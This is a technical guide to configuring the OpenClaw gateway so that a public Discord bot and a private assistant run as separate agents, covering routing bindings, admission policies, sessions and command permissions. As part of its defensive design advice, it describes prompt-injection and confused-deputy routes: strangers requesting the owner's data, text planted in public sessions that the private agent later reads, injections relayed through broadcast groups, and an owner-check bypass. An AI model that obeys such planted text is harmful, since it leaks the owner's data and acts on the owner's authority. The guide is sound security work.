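# Separating a public chat bot from a private AI assistant by routing channels to different agents

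## Why a public bot and a private assistant are separated

A self-hosted AI assistant is software that a person runs on their own computer, or on a server they rent, to connect a language model to the chat apps they already use. The owner messages it as they would a colleague, and it answers mail, moves appointments, edits files or runs commands using the passwords and permissions the owner has given it. Its central part is the gateway, a long-running program that connects to the chat services, receives messages, runs the model and sends the replies. One gateway can serve several chat services. Each service is called a channel, and each login on it, such as one Discord bot or one WhatsApp number, is called an account.

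An owner may want to let other people use the bot, such as members of a Discord server who have questions about a software project. But the assistant has access to the owner's mail, which it could expose to these strangers. One solution is to run two agents behind the same gateway, a private one with full access and a public one with very little, with routing rules that send each channel to the right agent.

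The documentation for OpenClaw, a free and open-source gateway, describes this arrangement in unusual detail. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first published the software in November 2025. Simon Willison (2026) traced its names through the version history: Warelay on 24 November 2025, CLAWDIS from 3 December, Clawdbot from 4 January 2026, Moltbot on 27 January and OpenClaw on 30 January. Its tagline changed from a WhatsApp relay to a gateway for AI agents and, by 19 December, to a "Personal AI Assistant". That last description still fits the security assumptions, because OpenClaw's *Security trust model* supports a gateway for one owner, or for a team whose members trust each other.

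### The path of a message

Suppose the owner sends a WhatsApp message asking their private agent, named "main", to move Thursday's dentist appointment. According to OpenClaw's *Gateway architecture*, a single gateway process holds all the chat connections on the machine, so the message arrives there first. Raw WhatsApp and Slack messages have very different formats, so an adapter for each channel converts them into a common object with a sender, a body, any attachments and some facts about the channel. freeCodeCamp's *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw* calls this step normalization. Voice notes also become text at this point, before the model receives anything.

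The gateway next applies its admission rules, the settings that determine whether it accepts a message from a given sender or group. Under the defaults described in OpenClaw's *Security*, most channels reply to a direct message from an unknown sender with a pairing code and don't process the message. A group must be on an allowlist, and the bot usually responds there only when someone mentions it. The owner has already approved their own number, so the dentist message goes through.

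The gateway selects an agent only after that. An agent is a language model plus the instructions, files, credentials, stored conversations and tool permissions it runs with. `main` is one such agent. Its workspace is the folder that holds its instructions, notes and files. According to OpenClaw's *Multi-agent routing*, this folder is `~/.openclaw/workspace` unless the owner chooses another location.

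A binding is a rule that assigns a message to an agent. In an example from OpenClaw's *Agent bindings*, one binding sends everything from a Discord account named "support" to a support agent with its own workspace, and another sends everything from all other Discord accounts to main. If several bindings match, the most specific one applies. A binding only picks the agent and doesn't grant access, so a binding for an account that never accepts a message has no effect.

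The gateway also selects a session, a stored conversation with its history. OpenClaw's *Messages* states that, by default, all direct chats go into the agent's main session, while each group gets its own. The dentist message therefore joins the same conversation as what the owner wrote to main in a Discord direct message that morning. If main is still busy with an earlier request, the gateway adds the new message to that run.

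During a run, the gateway combines the agent's instructions, the session's history and the new message into a prompt and sends it to the model. The model returns either text or a request to use a tool, for instance to look up Thursday in the calendar. If it requests a tool, the gateway runs the tool, adds the result to the prompt and calls the model again. The gateway repeats this until the model gives a final answer.

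A tool policy lists the tools an agent may and may not call, and the gateway enforces it whatever the model writes. If an agent's policy denies `exec`, the tool that runs shell commands, no chat message can restore it, because OpenClaw gives a denial priority over everything else. If the policy's allow list has entries, OpenClaw also blocks any tool not on it. A sandbox limits what the permitted tools can touch. It is a container or similar enclosure, cut off from the host's files and processes, so a file-reading tool inside it reads the container's files instead of the owner's. According to OpenClaw's *Sandboxing*, the sandbox is off by default, and the gateway process stays outside it even when the owner turns it on.

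When the loop ends, the gateway splits the answer to fit the channel's length limit and sends it back from the same WhatsApp number.

### One agent for two audiences

Suppose the owner invites main's Discord bot into an open server and loosens the admission rules so that anyone there can write to it. A stranger asks what the owner is doing on Thursday. The message passes admission, and a binding sends it to main. The tool policy permits main's calendar tool because the owner needs it, so main can look up the answer and post it where everyone in the server can read it. The model might decline, but if it doesn't, no component has malfunctioned. OpenClaw puts most failures in this class, in which "someone messaged the bot and the bot did what they asked."

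In computer security, a program in main's position is called a confused deputy. It has legitimate authority, and someone without that authority gets it to act on their behalf. The stranger has no login for the owner's calendar but can reach it through main, which does. As a general rule in OpenClaw, everyone who can message an agent with tools shares the authority its owner delegated to it. That is fine among colleagues who trust each other, but between the owner and an open Discord server there is a trust boundary, which one party's actions must not cross to gain another party's authority or data. If one agent with one set of permissions serves both sides, that boundary depends almost entirely on the model's judgement.

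Strangers can influence a model's judgement through the text it reads. Prompt injection is text that a model reads as data but follows as an instruction, against the operator's wishes. The examples in OpenClaw's *Prompt injection* are often blunt, such as a request to paste the contents of the `~/.openclaw` folder. Newer models resist this much better than older ones. OpenClaw cites a crowdsourced contest from 2026 with 272,000 attacks across 41 scenarios. Attacks succeeded 0.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro, and newer models have since overtaken both.

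Those figures understate the risk to a public bot. The contest counted an attack as successful only if the agent both carried out the harmful action and hid it from the user, but a stranger who wants the owner's calendar doesn't need the action hidden. A stranger can also keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 0.5% chance of success, two hundred messages give about a 63% chance of at least one success. Attackers who adapt to the defences do far better, and OpenClaw acknowledges published success rates above 80% against state-of-the-art defences. The project treats an injected instruction as a bug only if the attack also gets past a tool policy, a login or a sandbox, and it closes other such reports. The owner therefore has to limit what the bot can do through its configuration.

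Sharing an agent also mixes its context. By default, a stranger's direct message to main would join the same session the owner uses for private conversations. OpenClaw's *Session management* warns that if several people can message an agent and nobody has changed the default, one person can see another's private messages. In a group, messages that weren't addressed to the bot can also enter its next prompt as background history. OpenClaw labels that history as untrusted, but the label is only more text for the model to weigh and doesn't block the messages.

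The owner could partly fix the single agent instead of adding a second. One setting gives each sender a separate session, which separates their histories but leaves the workspace, credentials and tools shared. Another, which OpenClaw calls `non-main`, sandboxes every session except the agent's main one, so group chats run in a container while the owner's own chat runs on the host. But direct messages share the main session by default, so if the owner uses only `non-main`, a stranger who moves from the server to a direct message also leaves the container. Using both settings closes this gap, and sandboxed sessions can have a stricter tool policy, so a careful owner could make one agent considerably safer. However, the owner's own group chats would then fall under the strangers' restrictions. Strangers would still be talking to a model that runs on the owner's instruction files, and one wrong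 setting would expose everything the main agent holds. A second agent can start nearly empty, so a mistake in its settings would expose less.

### The two agents and the four harms

An owner might run two agents on one gateway. The agent "main" can access the owner's mail, calendar and files, and answers the owner on a personal WhatsApp account and through a default Discord bot. The agent "public" answers strangers through a second Discord bot, in a server that anyone may join. Bindings send the second bot's messages to "public" and everything else to "main". The sample profiles in OpenClaw's *Configuration* include a similar pair, an unrestricted agent named "personal" and one named "public" that always runs in a sandbox and cannot read files, write files or run commands.

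The separation is meant to prevent four harms, the most obvious of which is strangers reading private data. A stranger may ask about the owner's week, or for the contents of `~/.openclaw`, where the gateway keeps its configuration and the agents' logins and stored conversations. Giving the public agent its own workspace does not prevent this, because a workspace is only the folder where an agent works by default. Without a sandbox, according to OpenClaw, the agent can still reach the rest of the disk through absolute file paths.

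A stranger could also act with the owner's authority by getting an agent to send mail from the owner's address or cancel a meeting. According to OpenClaw, agents that have its message tool can by default send messages across conversations and chat services, so a request typed in Discord could result in a WhatsApp message from the owner's number. If the public agent has that tool, a stranger may be able to send such a message without going through the main agent.

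A stranger reaching the host machine is worse, because that access makes the other harms possible too. By default, OpenClaw lets an agent run commands on the host without approval, a deliberate convenience for a single trusted operator. It also treats anyone who can change the files in `~/.openclaw` as a trusted operator. A stranger who got the agent to run one suitable command could therefore rewrite the bindings and tool policies meant to contain them.

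The remaining, slower harm comes from planted text that the private assistant later obeys. A stranger posts the text in the public server without ever writing to main. Some days later, the owner asks main to summarise the week's questions. Main, which has access to mail and a shell, then reads the planted text in public's stored conversations while doing a task the owner did set. The default settings allow this, because an agent running outside a sandbox can use session tools to list, read, search or write to every agent's sessions. Putting public in a sandbox restricts what public can read but, according to OpenClaw, does not hide public's transcripts from main.

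Ordinary private chats carry the same risk. Palo Alto Networks' *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis* describes an attack hidden in a forwarded "Good morning" message, and an assistant that treats a link from an unknown sender the same way as one from family. Such text can reach the main agent through email or a web page without a public bot, and routing Discord to a second agent does not prevent this.

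## Writing the rules that send each message to an agent

The owner divides messages between the main and public agents by writing bindings in the gateway's configuration file. Each binding names one agent under `agentId` and describes the messages it covers under `match`. The gateway compares each admitted message with these descriptions to pick the agent.

### The fields a binding can match

Every binding needs an `agentId` and a `match.channel`. The other fields are optional and narrow the rule.

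| Field | What it matches | Example |
|---|---|---|
| `channel` | One chat service | Discord |
| `accountId` | One login on that service, or every login if the value is `"*"` | The second Discord bot |
| `peer` | One conversation | The owner's direct chat with a bot |
| `guildId` | One Discord server | The open server |
| `teamId` | One Slack team | A company's Slack |
| `roles` | Roles that a Discord server gives its members | Moderators |

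"Guild" is Discord's internal name for a server. A peer has an ID and a kind, which is `direct`, `group` or `channel`. Confusingly, the `channel` kind means a single room inside a server, such as #help, while `match.channel` means the whole chat service. A display name won't match, so the ID has to be the stable one the service assigns, such as a Discord room's long number or a WhatsApp sender's phone number in international form.

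If a binding has several fields, all of them must match. A rule with the open server's `guildId` and the #help room as its `peer` therefore applies only in #help. On 14 February 2026, OpenClaw merged a fix, recorded in the history of its *Channel Routing* (2026), that stopped bindings for one peer from matching the whole guild. Before the fix, an owner who routed a private #admin room to main could have routed the rest of the server there too.

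### Which binding applies when several match

A message in #help may match one rule for the room, another for the server and a third for the bot account. The gateway tries the most specific kind of rule first. OpenClaw's *Channels & routing* gives the full order:

1. a rule for this exact peer
2. in a thread, a rule for the room that contains it
3. a rule for every peer of one kind, such as all direct chats
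4. a rule for a Discord server and certain roles in it
5. a rule for a Discord server
6. a rule for a Slack team
7. a rule for one account
8. a rule for every account on the channel, written `accountId: "*"`

If no rule matches, the gateway looks for a fallback owner, and in a setup with several agents it usually finds none and stops.

Rule order in the file matters only between rules at the same level, where the first match applies. In one of OpenClaw's older samples, one rule sends a personal WhatsApp account to an agent called "home", and a later rule sends one group on that account to "work". The group still goes to "work" because a rule for an exact peer outranks a rule for an account.

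Ordinary code chooses the agent before any model sees the message. A third-party guide to OpenClaw's source code describes a version in which the function `resolveAgentRoute` selects the agent and caches up to 4,000 routes. Each route's cache key includes the channel, account, peer, guild, team, member roles and direct-message session setting, but not the message text. A stranger who writes "I am the owner, transfer me to main" therefore gets the same agent as one who writes "hello" in the same place.

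The stranger can still change which rule applies by writing to a different bot, moving from the server to a direct message, opening a thread or acquiring a role. Roles need particular care, because anyone who can assign them on the Discord server can change which agent a person reaches through a role rule. If such a rule leads to main, the owner is trusting every administrator of that server to control who can reach it.

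Bindings also apply only to messages that arrive from a chat service. They don't control what agents with session tools send each other afterwards.

### A configuration for the two agents

The running example has three accounts: the owner's WhatsApp number, with the ID "personal", main's Discord bot, with the ID "default", and the bot in the open server, here called "community". The owner sets up these accounts separately, since a binding can't create one. In the current format the routing then looks like this:

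```json5
{
  agents: {
    ownership: "explicit",
    entries: {
      main: { workspace: "~/.openclaw/workspace" },
      public: { workspace: "~/.openclaw/workspace-public" },
    },
  },
  bindings: [
    // Rule 1
    {
      agentId: "public",
      match: { channel: "discord", accountId: "community" },
      session: { dmScope: "per-channel-peer" },
    },
    // Rule 2
    { agentId: "main", match: { channel: "discord", accountId: "default" } },
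    // Rule 3
    { agentId: "main", match: { channel: "whatsapp", accountId: "personal" } },
  ],
}
```

The names under `entries` are the agents' IDs, and `ownership: "explicit"` makes the gateway require a stated owner for every message. This file only routes messages and doesn't yet restrict the `public` agent's tools or sandbox it, so the owner shouldn't open the server with this configuration alone.

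The `session` line in rule 1 gives a separate session to each stranger who messages the community bot privately, instead of the shared default. A similar option, `groupScope`, can merge rooms into the agent's main session, but a public bot should keep the default setting of one session per room.

The next table follows nine messages through these rules, assuming that each has passed admission.

| Message | Rule that applies | Result |
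|---|---|---|
| A stranger mentions the community bot in the open server | 1 | public, in the session for that room |
| A stranger sends the community bot a direct message | 1 | public, in a session for that sender |
| Someone mentions the community bot in a thread | 1, since neither the thread nor its room has a rule | public, in the thread's own session |
| The owner writes to the community bot | 1 | public |
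| The owner sends the default bot a direct message | 2 | main, in its main session |
| The owner writes on WhatsApp | 3 | main, in the same main session |
| A stranger sends the default bot a direct message | 2 | main |
| Someone writes to a newly added Discord bot, "events" | None | `AGENT_SELECTION_REQUIRED` |
| Someone writes on Telegram, which the owner has connected but not bound | None | `AGENT_SELECTION_REQUIRED` |

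The owner rightly gets no special treatment in the open server. Rule 1 matches the bot that received the message, regardless of who wrote it, so the owner can't accidentally bring main into a public room by asking the community bot a question. Rule 2 doesn't check the sender either, which makes the seventh row the dangerous one. Only the admission rules keep strangers from reaching main through its bot.

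When no rule mentions a thread's ID, the gateway uses the rule for the thread's parent room, so the owner doesn't need to write one for each thread. Suppose the owner adds a third agent for documentation questions and binds the #help room to it. Each thread opened under #help has a new ID, but the gateway still sends it to the documentation agent.

Direct messages share the main session's history, but OpenClaw applies the sandbox and tool policy under a separate key for each direct-message chat. The `non-main` sandbox setting therefore keeps a stranger's direct message to a single shared agent in the container.

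Bindings can't assign gateway work that doesn't begin with a chat message. In the current format, OpenClaw's sample sets the agent separately for the heartbeat (a run that the gateway starts periodically) and for voice conversations. In a setup like this one, both should be set to main.

### Four mistakes in the rules

A rule with `match: { channel: "discord" }` covers only the default Discord account. If an owner meant it to send every Discord bot's messages to the public agent, the community bot has no rule, and the gateway reports `AGENT_SELECTION_REQUIRED` when a stranger writes to it. The same limit applies to rules that also name a peer, so a rule for the #help room without an `accountId` has no effect on messages that arrive through the community bot.

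It's also easy to mistake which account is the default. OpenClaw's older routing guide states that the owner can choose it with a `defaultAccount` setting. Without that setting, the gateway uses an account named "default" if there is one, and otherwise the first account ID in sorted order. If the two Discord bots are named "owner" and "community", the default could therefore be "community", and a rule meant for the private bot might apply to the public one. Including an `accountId` in every binding prevents this.

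The opposite mistake is a rule that covers too much. The support-bot example in OpenClaw's documentation has one, a binding to main with `accountId: "*"`. The older guide recommends the wildcard so that bindings "keep working if you add accounts later". That's convenient for one person with several private bots, but risky when one of the bots is public. With this rule in the running example, the "events" bot would answer with main from the moment the owner connected it.

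This would cause no error. The new bot would reply, probably well, and the only sign the owner notices might be that its sessions begin with `agent:main` instead of `agent:public`. If the owner wants a catch-all, it should lead to the public agent. The worst result is then a private bot that can't open the calendar, which its owner will discover quickly and without harm. Each channel needs its own catch-all, because every binding has to name a channel.

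A binding may also name an agent that doesn't exist, because the owner mistyped its name or deleted it. In current versions, the gateway reports `AGENT_SELECTION_REQUIRED`, and the owner has to correct the `agentId`. According to the third-party guide to OpenClaw's source, older code replaced a missing agent with the default one so that the gateway wouldn't crash. If the owner had misspelled "public" in rule 1, strangers' messages would have gone to main.

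The remaining mistake is putting rules in the wrong order. Suppose the owner wants moderators of the open server to reach a "mods" agent with a few more tools, and ordinary members to reach public. Both rules name the server and a role, so they rank equally and the first match wins. If the rule for members comes first, a moderator who also has the member role always gets public, again with no error. In this case moderators only miss out on tools, but if the first rule led to a more powerful agent, people could get tools they weren't meant to have. When rules share a level, narrow ones should come before broad ones.

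It is unclear whether a member must have every role that a binding lists. The guide to the older source states that they must, while OpenClaw's binding reference specifies only that the gateway evaluates roles together with the server. The owner can avoid this uncertainty by listing only one role in each binding.

By default, the gateway applies valid changes to bindings automatically. If the owner has turned reloading off with `gateway.reload.mode`, the old rules stay in force until the gateway restarts. The command `openclaw agents list --bindings` prints the current assignments.

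### When no rule matches

Earlier in 2026, forgetting a rule could expose the private assistant. According to the older text of OpenClaw's *Channel routing*, an unmatched message went to the agent marked `default: true`. If no agent was marked, it went to the first one in the list, and if there was no list, it went to `main`. An owner who began with a private assistant and added a public bot later would naturally have the private one first in the list.

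Under that fallback, the last two rows of the routing table would both end at `main`. A missing `accountId` was worse. OpenClaw's oldest multi-agent examples bound whole channels without an `accountId`, with a note that owners of several accounts should add it. Someone who copied the pattern to send Discord to `public` would have covered only the default bot. Messages to the community bot would have matched no rule and gone to `main`, even though the file appeared to send all of Discord to `public`.

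The current format replaces `agents.list` with `agents.entries` and retires the `default` marker. If a configuration has several agents and explicit ownership, and no rule matches a message, the gateway now selects no agent and reports `AGENT_SELECTION_REQUIRED`. This is a large improvement for public bots, because a forgotten rule now leaves the message unanswered, whereas before it could give a stranger access to the owner's calendar.

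The gateway keeps some fallbacks, mainly so that older installations still work. It accepts the old `default: true` marker and can preserve the default owner that the marker named. The migration tool, `openclaw doctor --fix`, converts that ownership into explicit bindings. The old catch-all may then remain as ordinary rules that send messages to main, so anyone who has upgraded should read the migrated list before inviting strangers. The gateway doesn't allow the marker together with `ownership: "explicit"`, which is a good reason to set explicit ownership.

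A gateway with exactly one agent also needs no bindings and sends everything to that agent. If an owner shuts down a public bot by deleting the public agent and its binding but leaves the bot's Discord account connected, main is the only agent left and receives the bot's messages. The owner can prevent this by disconnecting the Discord account first.

The last exception is an owner that the caller supplies, for instance when someone starts a run from the command line and names an agent with `--agent`. A person with access to the machine makes that choice deliberately, so it doesn't weaken the routing of chat messages.

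### Separate accounts or one shared account

The running example uses one Discord bot for each agent. An owner could instead keep a single bot and divide its conversations by peer. The safe way to write this is to send only the owner's direct chat to main and everything else on the account to public:

```json5
bindings: [
  {
    agentId: "main",
    match: {
      channel: "discord",
      accountId: "default",
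      peer: { kind: "direct", id: "OWNER_USER_ID" },
    },
  },
  { agentId: "public", match: { channel: "discord", accountId: "default" } },
]
```

If the owner mistypes their own ID here, their messages go to public, which is annoying but harmless. The reverse arrangement uses a `guildId` rule to send the open server to public and sends the rest of the account to main. It looks just as reasonable but is much worse, because direct messages don't belong to any server. A stranger's messages in the server go to public as intended, but if they write to the bot privately, the server rule doesn't match and the account rule sends them to main.

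Even the safe version has a weakness because, according to OpenClaw's older guide, the rules for accepting direct messages on WhatsApp apply to a whole account and can't differ between the agents behind it. If the agents share a public number, the owner has to accept messages from strangers on the same account where main answers, and only the peer rule keeps those messages from reaching main. With two accounts, the owner can open one to the public and keep the other to themselves. A stranger would then usually reach main only if both a binding and the admission rules were wrong.

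When both agents share an account, they also reply from the same number or bot name, so someone reading the chat can't tell which of them wrote a message. If main posts in the wrong conversation, the message looks like an ordinary reply from the public bot.

Separate accounts take some effort to set up. On Discord, the owner creates a second bot, copies its token and turns on Message Content Intent, which lets the bot read the text of messages. On Telegram, the owner registers a second bot through BotFather. WhatsApp is the hardest because each account needs its own phone number. An owner with only one number may accept splitting one account by peer among people they know.

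Dividing by peer suits audiences who are already partly trusted. *Multi-Agent Architecture* describes a working OpenClaw gateway with ten agents. The owner's direct messages go to a main agent with full access, family members' direct messages to a family agent, iMessage group chats to a group agent, and one especially busy group to its own agent. Another agent takes all WhatsApp traffic. Relatives and friends are unlikely to look for a gap in the bindings, but someone in an open Discord server might, so a second bot is worth setting up for that audience.

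### Several agents in one conversation

Bindings send each message to one agent. A broadcast group is a separate setting that runs several agents on the same message, and it takes priority over ordinary bindings. When OpenClaw added the feature in version 2026.1.9, it worked only on WhatsApp, according to an older text of OpenClaw's *Broadcast groups*. The current text also lists other channels, including Discord, Slack and Telegram, and still labels the feature experimental.

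The owner lists the agents under a key made of the channel and the peer, such as `discord:123456789`. Each agent keeps its own session, workspace and tools, and by default they all run at once. A group can have up to 16 agents. Configuration checks reject the names of agents that don't exist, so a misspelled name can't silently select a different agent.

Running two restricted agents in a public room could be useful, with one answering questions about the software and the other checking the answers against its manual. Adding main would undo the separation for that room. The binding to public would no longer determine which agent answers, and the gateway would run main on strangers' messages with all of main's tools.

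Having main answer only when mentioned wouldn't keep strangers from reaching it. By default, the gateway selects the agents that a message mentions by name for the first round, so a stranger could summon main by typing its handle. If the message names no agents, the gateway selects every agent in the group. On Discord, Slack and Telegram, mentioning any agent in the group can also satisfy the room's requirement that someone mention the bot. Code still makes the selection, but unlike with a binding, the selection depends on what the stranger writes.

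Broadcast groups can also carry text from one agent to another. The owner can allow up to four rounds, and after the first, agents see one another's final replies from the previous round and may add something new. OpenClaw limits each reply to 4,000 characters and the combined text to 16,000, which is more than enough for a prompt injection. If a stranger persuaded the public agent to repeat an instruction in its reply, the main agent could receive it in the next round as another agent's contribution. The default of one round prevents this, but the main agent would still read the stranger's original message. A broadcast group in the open server should therefore contain only agents that the owner would be willing to expose to strangers individually.

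## Deciding who may reach each agent

The gateway checks bindings only after the channel has accepted a message, so the owner needs separate rules to restrict access to main's accounts and open the community bot to the public. OpenClaw lists using bindings for access control as a common mistake. The access rules cover direct messages and groups, and another check determines who may use slash commands.

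### Direct messages

The `dmPolicy` setting controls who can send a bot private messages. The owner can set it for a whole channel or for one account. OpenClaw's *Access control and allowlists* gives four possible values for it.

| Value | What the gateway does when an unknown person writes |
|---|---|
| `pairing` (default) | Replies with a code and doesn't process messages until the owner approves it |
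| `allowlist` | Ignores the message and sends no code |
| `open` | Accepts the message, provided that `allowFrom`, the list of permitted senders, contains `"*"` |
| `disabled` | Ignores the message, as it does every direct message |

A pairing code has eight characters and expires after an hour. The owner can approve it on the gateway's control page or with the command `openclaw pairing approve`. According to OpenClaw's *Pairing*, an approval covers only direct messages on one account, so someone approved on the community bot can't write to main's bot.

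Pairing works well for an assistant that a few acquaintances share, but it suits neither agent here. On the community bot, the owner would have to approve every stranger by hand. An account can also have only three pending requests, so three unanswered ones could block everyone else for an hour. WhatsApp has no separate bot user, according to OpenClaw's *Groups*, and the gateway works through the owner's account. With pairing on, a plumber who texted the owner for the first time would get a code in reply. An allowlist that contains only the owner's number avoids this.

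The first approval can also grant far more than permission to chat. If the gateway has no command owner yet, approving a code from the command line makes that sender the command owner, who can restart the gateway, change its configuration and approve commands. Adding a sender to `allowFrom` by hand doesn't have this effect. An owner who has only added their own ID to main's allowlist could therefore accidentally make a friend the command owner of the whole gateway by approving them on the community bot. The control page offers command ownership as a separate checkbox. The owner can prevent this by adding their own ID to `commands.ownerAllowFrom` before approving anyone.

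Older gateways stored approvals in JSON files under `~/.openclaw/credentials`, but current ones read them only from a database, `~/.openclaw/state/openclaw.sqlite`. Deleting a name from one of the old files therefore no longer revokes access.

### Groups and mentions

For a group message, the gateway checks `groupPolicy` first, then the group and sender allowlists, then whether someone mentioned the bot. By default, `groupPolicy` is `allowlist`, and an empty allowlist blocks every group. Setting it to `disabled` blocks all groups regardless of the lists, while `open` skips the lists and leaves only the mention requirement. OpenClaw's guidance describes `open` as normal for a private room of colleagues or relatives, but recommends sender lists or a mention requirement where strangers can join.

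On Discord, the allowlist consists of servers and, optionally, rooms within them. OpenClaw's *Discord access control* warns that if a server's entry names no rooms, the bot works in every room it can see, but once the owner adds one room, the gateway denies all the others. That helps the owner of a public bot, because listing only #help also keeps the bot out of the moderators' room. Threads follow the entry for their parent room. The gateway accepts room names as well as IDs, but IDs are safer because administrators can rename rooms.

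A server entry can also list permitted users and roles, and a sender needs to match only one of the two lists. For the open server, the owner can omit both lists to admit every member.

The mention requirement keeps a bot from answering every message in a busy room, but anyone there can still trigger it by typing a mention. On Discord, a reply to one of the bot's messages also counts as a mention, and the owner can't turn that off. If the owner hasn't set any mention patterns, the gateway derives them from the agent's name and emoji. A public agent named "Help" might then answer many questions in #help from people who didn't mean to call it. Setting `mentionPatterns: []` for that agent means that only Discord's own mentions and replies trigger it.

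### Slash commands

A slash command is a message such as `/reset` that the gateway carries out itself. Neither the model's judgement nor the agent's instructions can block it, so the gateway has to check the sender.

By default, the channel's allowlists and pairing approvals also determine who can use commands. This is convenient for a private bot, but on a public one, the `"*"` that lets strangers chat also lets them use commands. An empty allowlist also opens commands to strangers. A stranger in #help could then use `/new` to discard the shared conversation and switch it to another, possibly more expensive, model.

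The owner can separate the two permissions with `commands.allowFrom`. Once that list exists, it alone determines who may use commands, according to OpenClaw's *Configuration — chat commands*. Discord may still show the commands to strangers, but those who try one get the reply "not authorized". They also can't use harmless commands, such as resetting their own private conversation, but that seems a minor loss.

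A second list, `commands.ownerAllowFrom`, controls who can run the most powerful commands. `/restart` is on by default, but several others are off, including `/config`, which edits the gateway's configuration, and `!`, which runs a shell command on the host.

An error in earlier versions shows why the owner should fill in both lists. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-44991* (2026), versions before 2026.4.21 could let a stranger pass the owner check for `/send`, `/config` or `/debug` on channels that enforced owner-only commands, if the channel accepted `"*"` and `commands.ownerAllowFrom` was empty. The code also used the wildcard for chatting when deciding who was an owner. A public bot was the kind of setup that exposed this flaw. Its severity score was 4.3 out of 10, and it didn't open the owner's tools or the host by itself.

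### Settings for the two agents

The following settings go into the same configuration file as the bindings. They leave out the bots' tokens.

```json5
{
  commands: {
    ownerAllowFrom: ["discord:OWNER_USER_ID"],
    allowFrom: {
      discord: ["user:OWNER_USER_ID"],
      whatsapp: ["OWNER_NUMBER"],
    },
  },
  channels: {
    whatsapp: {
      accounts: {
        personal: {
          dmPolicy: "allowlist",
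          allowFrom: ["OWNER_NUMBER"],
          groupPolicy: "disabled",
        },
      },
    },
    discord: {
      accounts: {
        // main's bot
        default: {
          dmPolicy: "allowlist",
          allowFrom: ["OWNER_USER_ID"],
          groupPolicy: "disabled",
        },
        // the public agent's bot
        community: {
          dmPolicy: "open",
          allowFrom: ["*"],
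          groupPolicy: "allowlist",
          guilds: {
            OPEN_SERVER_ID: {
              requireMention: true,
              channels: { HELP_ROOM_ID: { enabled: true } },
            },
          },
        },
      },
    },
  },
}
```

With these settings, the gateway ignores a stranger who writes to main's bot, so it never applies the binding to main. The community bot answers anyone who writes to it privately or mentions it in #help. If the owner wants the bot to answer only in the server, `dmPolicy: "disabled"` is simpler and makes the wildcard unnecessary. For Telegram, where anyone who finds or guesses a bot's name can write to it, OpenClaw reserves `open` for intentionally public bots with tightly restricted tools. The same caution makes sense on Discord.

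The wildcard's placement under `community`, not directly under `discord`, matters because an account without its own policy inherits the channel's, as OpenClaw's *Configuration — shared channel policies* explains. If an owner wrote `dmPolicy: "open"` and `allowFrom: ["*"]` at the channel level and gave main's bot no policy of its own, both bots would be open, even though the bindings would still look correct.

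When the owner saves changes to these policies in the control page, they apply to new Discord messages without a restart. The changes don't stop a reply already in progress, so a user the owner has just removed may still get one more answer.

### Keeping strangers' conversations apart

Direct messages share one session by default, so once strangers can write privately to the public agent, they also need protection from each other. If one person describes a security hole in their company's installation, the model could easily repeat it to the next person who asks what problems people have reported.

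The setting `session.dmScope` controls this. OpenClaw offers four values:

- `main`, the default, puts all direct messages into the agent's main session.
- `per-peer` gives each sender one session across all channels.
- `per-channel-peer` gives each sender a separate session on each channel.
- `per-account-channel-peer` also separates the accounts on a channel.

The binding for the community bot already sets `per-channel-peer`, which is enough while the public agent has only one Discord bot. If the agent had two, `per-account-channel-peer` would keep a person's conversations with each bot separate. Setting the scope on the binding doesn't affect main, so the owner can start a conversation with main on WhatsApp and continue it on Discord. A global `per-channel-peer` would split that conversation unless the owner also linked their two identities with `session.identityLinks`.

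Separate sessions don't keep conversations confidential, because all the public agent's sessions share a workspace. If the agent saves what one stranger tells it in its memory file, `MEMORY.md`, it can use that information in another stranger's session. An optional setting, `memory.search.rememberAcrossConversations`, also lets an agent bring text from one private conversation into another. OpenClaw intends it for a personal or fully trusted agent, so it should stay off for the public agent. `dmScope` also doesn't restrict session tools, which can read other sessions directly.

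Everyone in #help shares the room's session, whatever the value of `dmScope`. By default, sessions don't reset automatically, so an instruction that someone plants in the room can remain in its history for a long time. The owner can shorten that time with `session.resetByType`, for instance by resetting group sessions after two hours without activity.

### Text from people who may not trigger the agent

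An allowlist determines whose message can start a run, but the prompt for that run can contain other people's words. Besides the stored messages that didn't mention the bot, the gateway may include a message the owner quotes, earlier messages from the thread, and details of forwarded messages.

This would matter if the owner added main to a group and allowed only themselves to trigger it. An instruction that a stranger planted there wouldn't start a run, but it would enter main's prompt when the owner later asked for a summary of the discussion, even though the stranger had never passed admission. Main would still have the owner's tools, because OpenClaw selects the tool policy based on who made the current request, not on everyone whose words appear in the prompt.

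The `contextVisibility` setting filters this additional text. Its default, `all`, keeps everything. The value `allowlist` keeps only text from people who pass the current allowlist checks, and `allowlist_quote` also keeps a message that the sender explicitly quotes. The owner can apply the setting globally, to one channel or to one account.

If main has to join a group, `allowlist` is the safest choice, although main's summaries will then omit most of what other people said. `allowlist_quote` is more useful but leaves a gap, because an owner might well quote a suspicious message and ask main to explain it. The settings above avoid the problem by keeping main out of groups. For the public agent, the filter does little in an open room, where everyone is allowed to trigger the bot. Setting the channel's `historyLimit` to 0 removes the stored group history, but the bot's answers will then ignore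 the preceding discussion.

By default, the model can see quoted text from people outside the allowlist. OpenClaw classes a report of this alone as a hardening issue rather than a vulnerability, which leaves the choice to the owner.

### Whether the sender is who the rules assume

Admission rules and bindings rely on facts about where a message came from. If a sender can change one of those facts, a correct rule can still let the wrong person in.

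In *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework*, Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu (2026) of Texas A&M University examined how often such failures occurred. They collected 470 security advisories filed against OpenClaw between 31 January and 15 April 2026. An advisory describes a vulnerability and usually its fix. The researchers classified the advisories by the part of the system at fault and by the kind of attack, and for representative cases they compared the code before and after the fix.

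| Part of the system | Advisories | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway's WebSocket interface, through which its components and operators connect | 121 | 25.7% |
| Channel input | 119 | 25.3% |
| Rules for which shell commands may run | 77 | 16.4% |
| Tool dispatch | 69 | 14.7% |
| Container boundary | 39 | 8.3% |
| Plugins and skills | 28 | 6.0% |
| Text in the model's context | 11 | 2.3% |
| Host operating system | 3 | 0.6% |
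| Connection to the model provider | 2 | 0.4% |
| Communication between agents | 1 | 0.2% |

These totals count past reports and don't measure how dangerous a current installation is. They partly reflect where researchers looked, and 73 of the reports came from one coordinated audit. Still, a quarter of the reports concerned channel input, which includes the checks that keep strangers away from main. OpenClaw had 15 channel adapters, and each implemented its own allowlist check.

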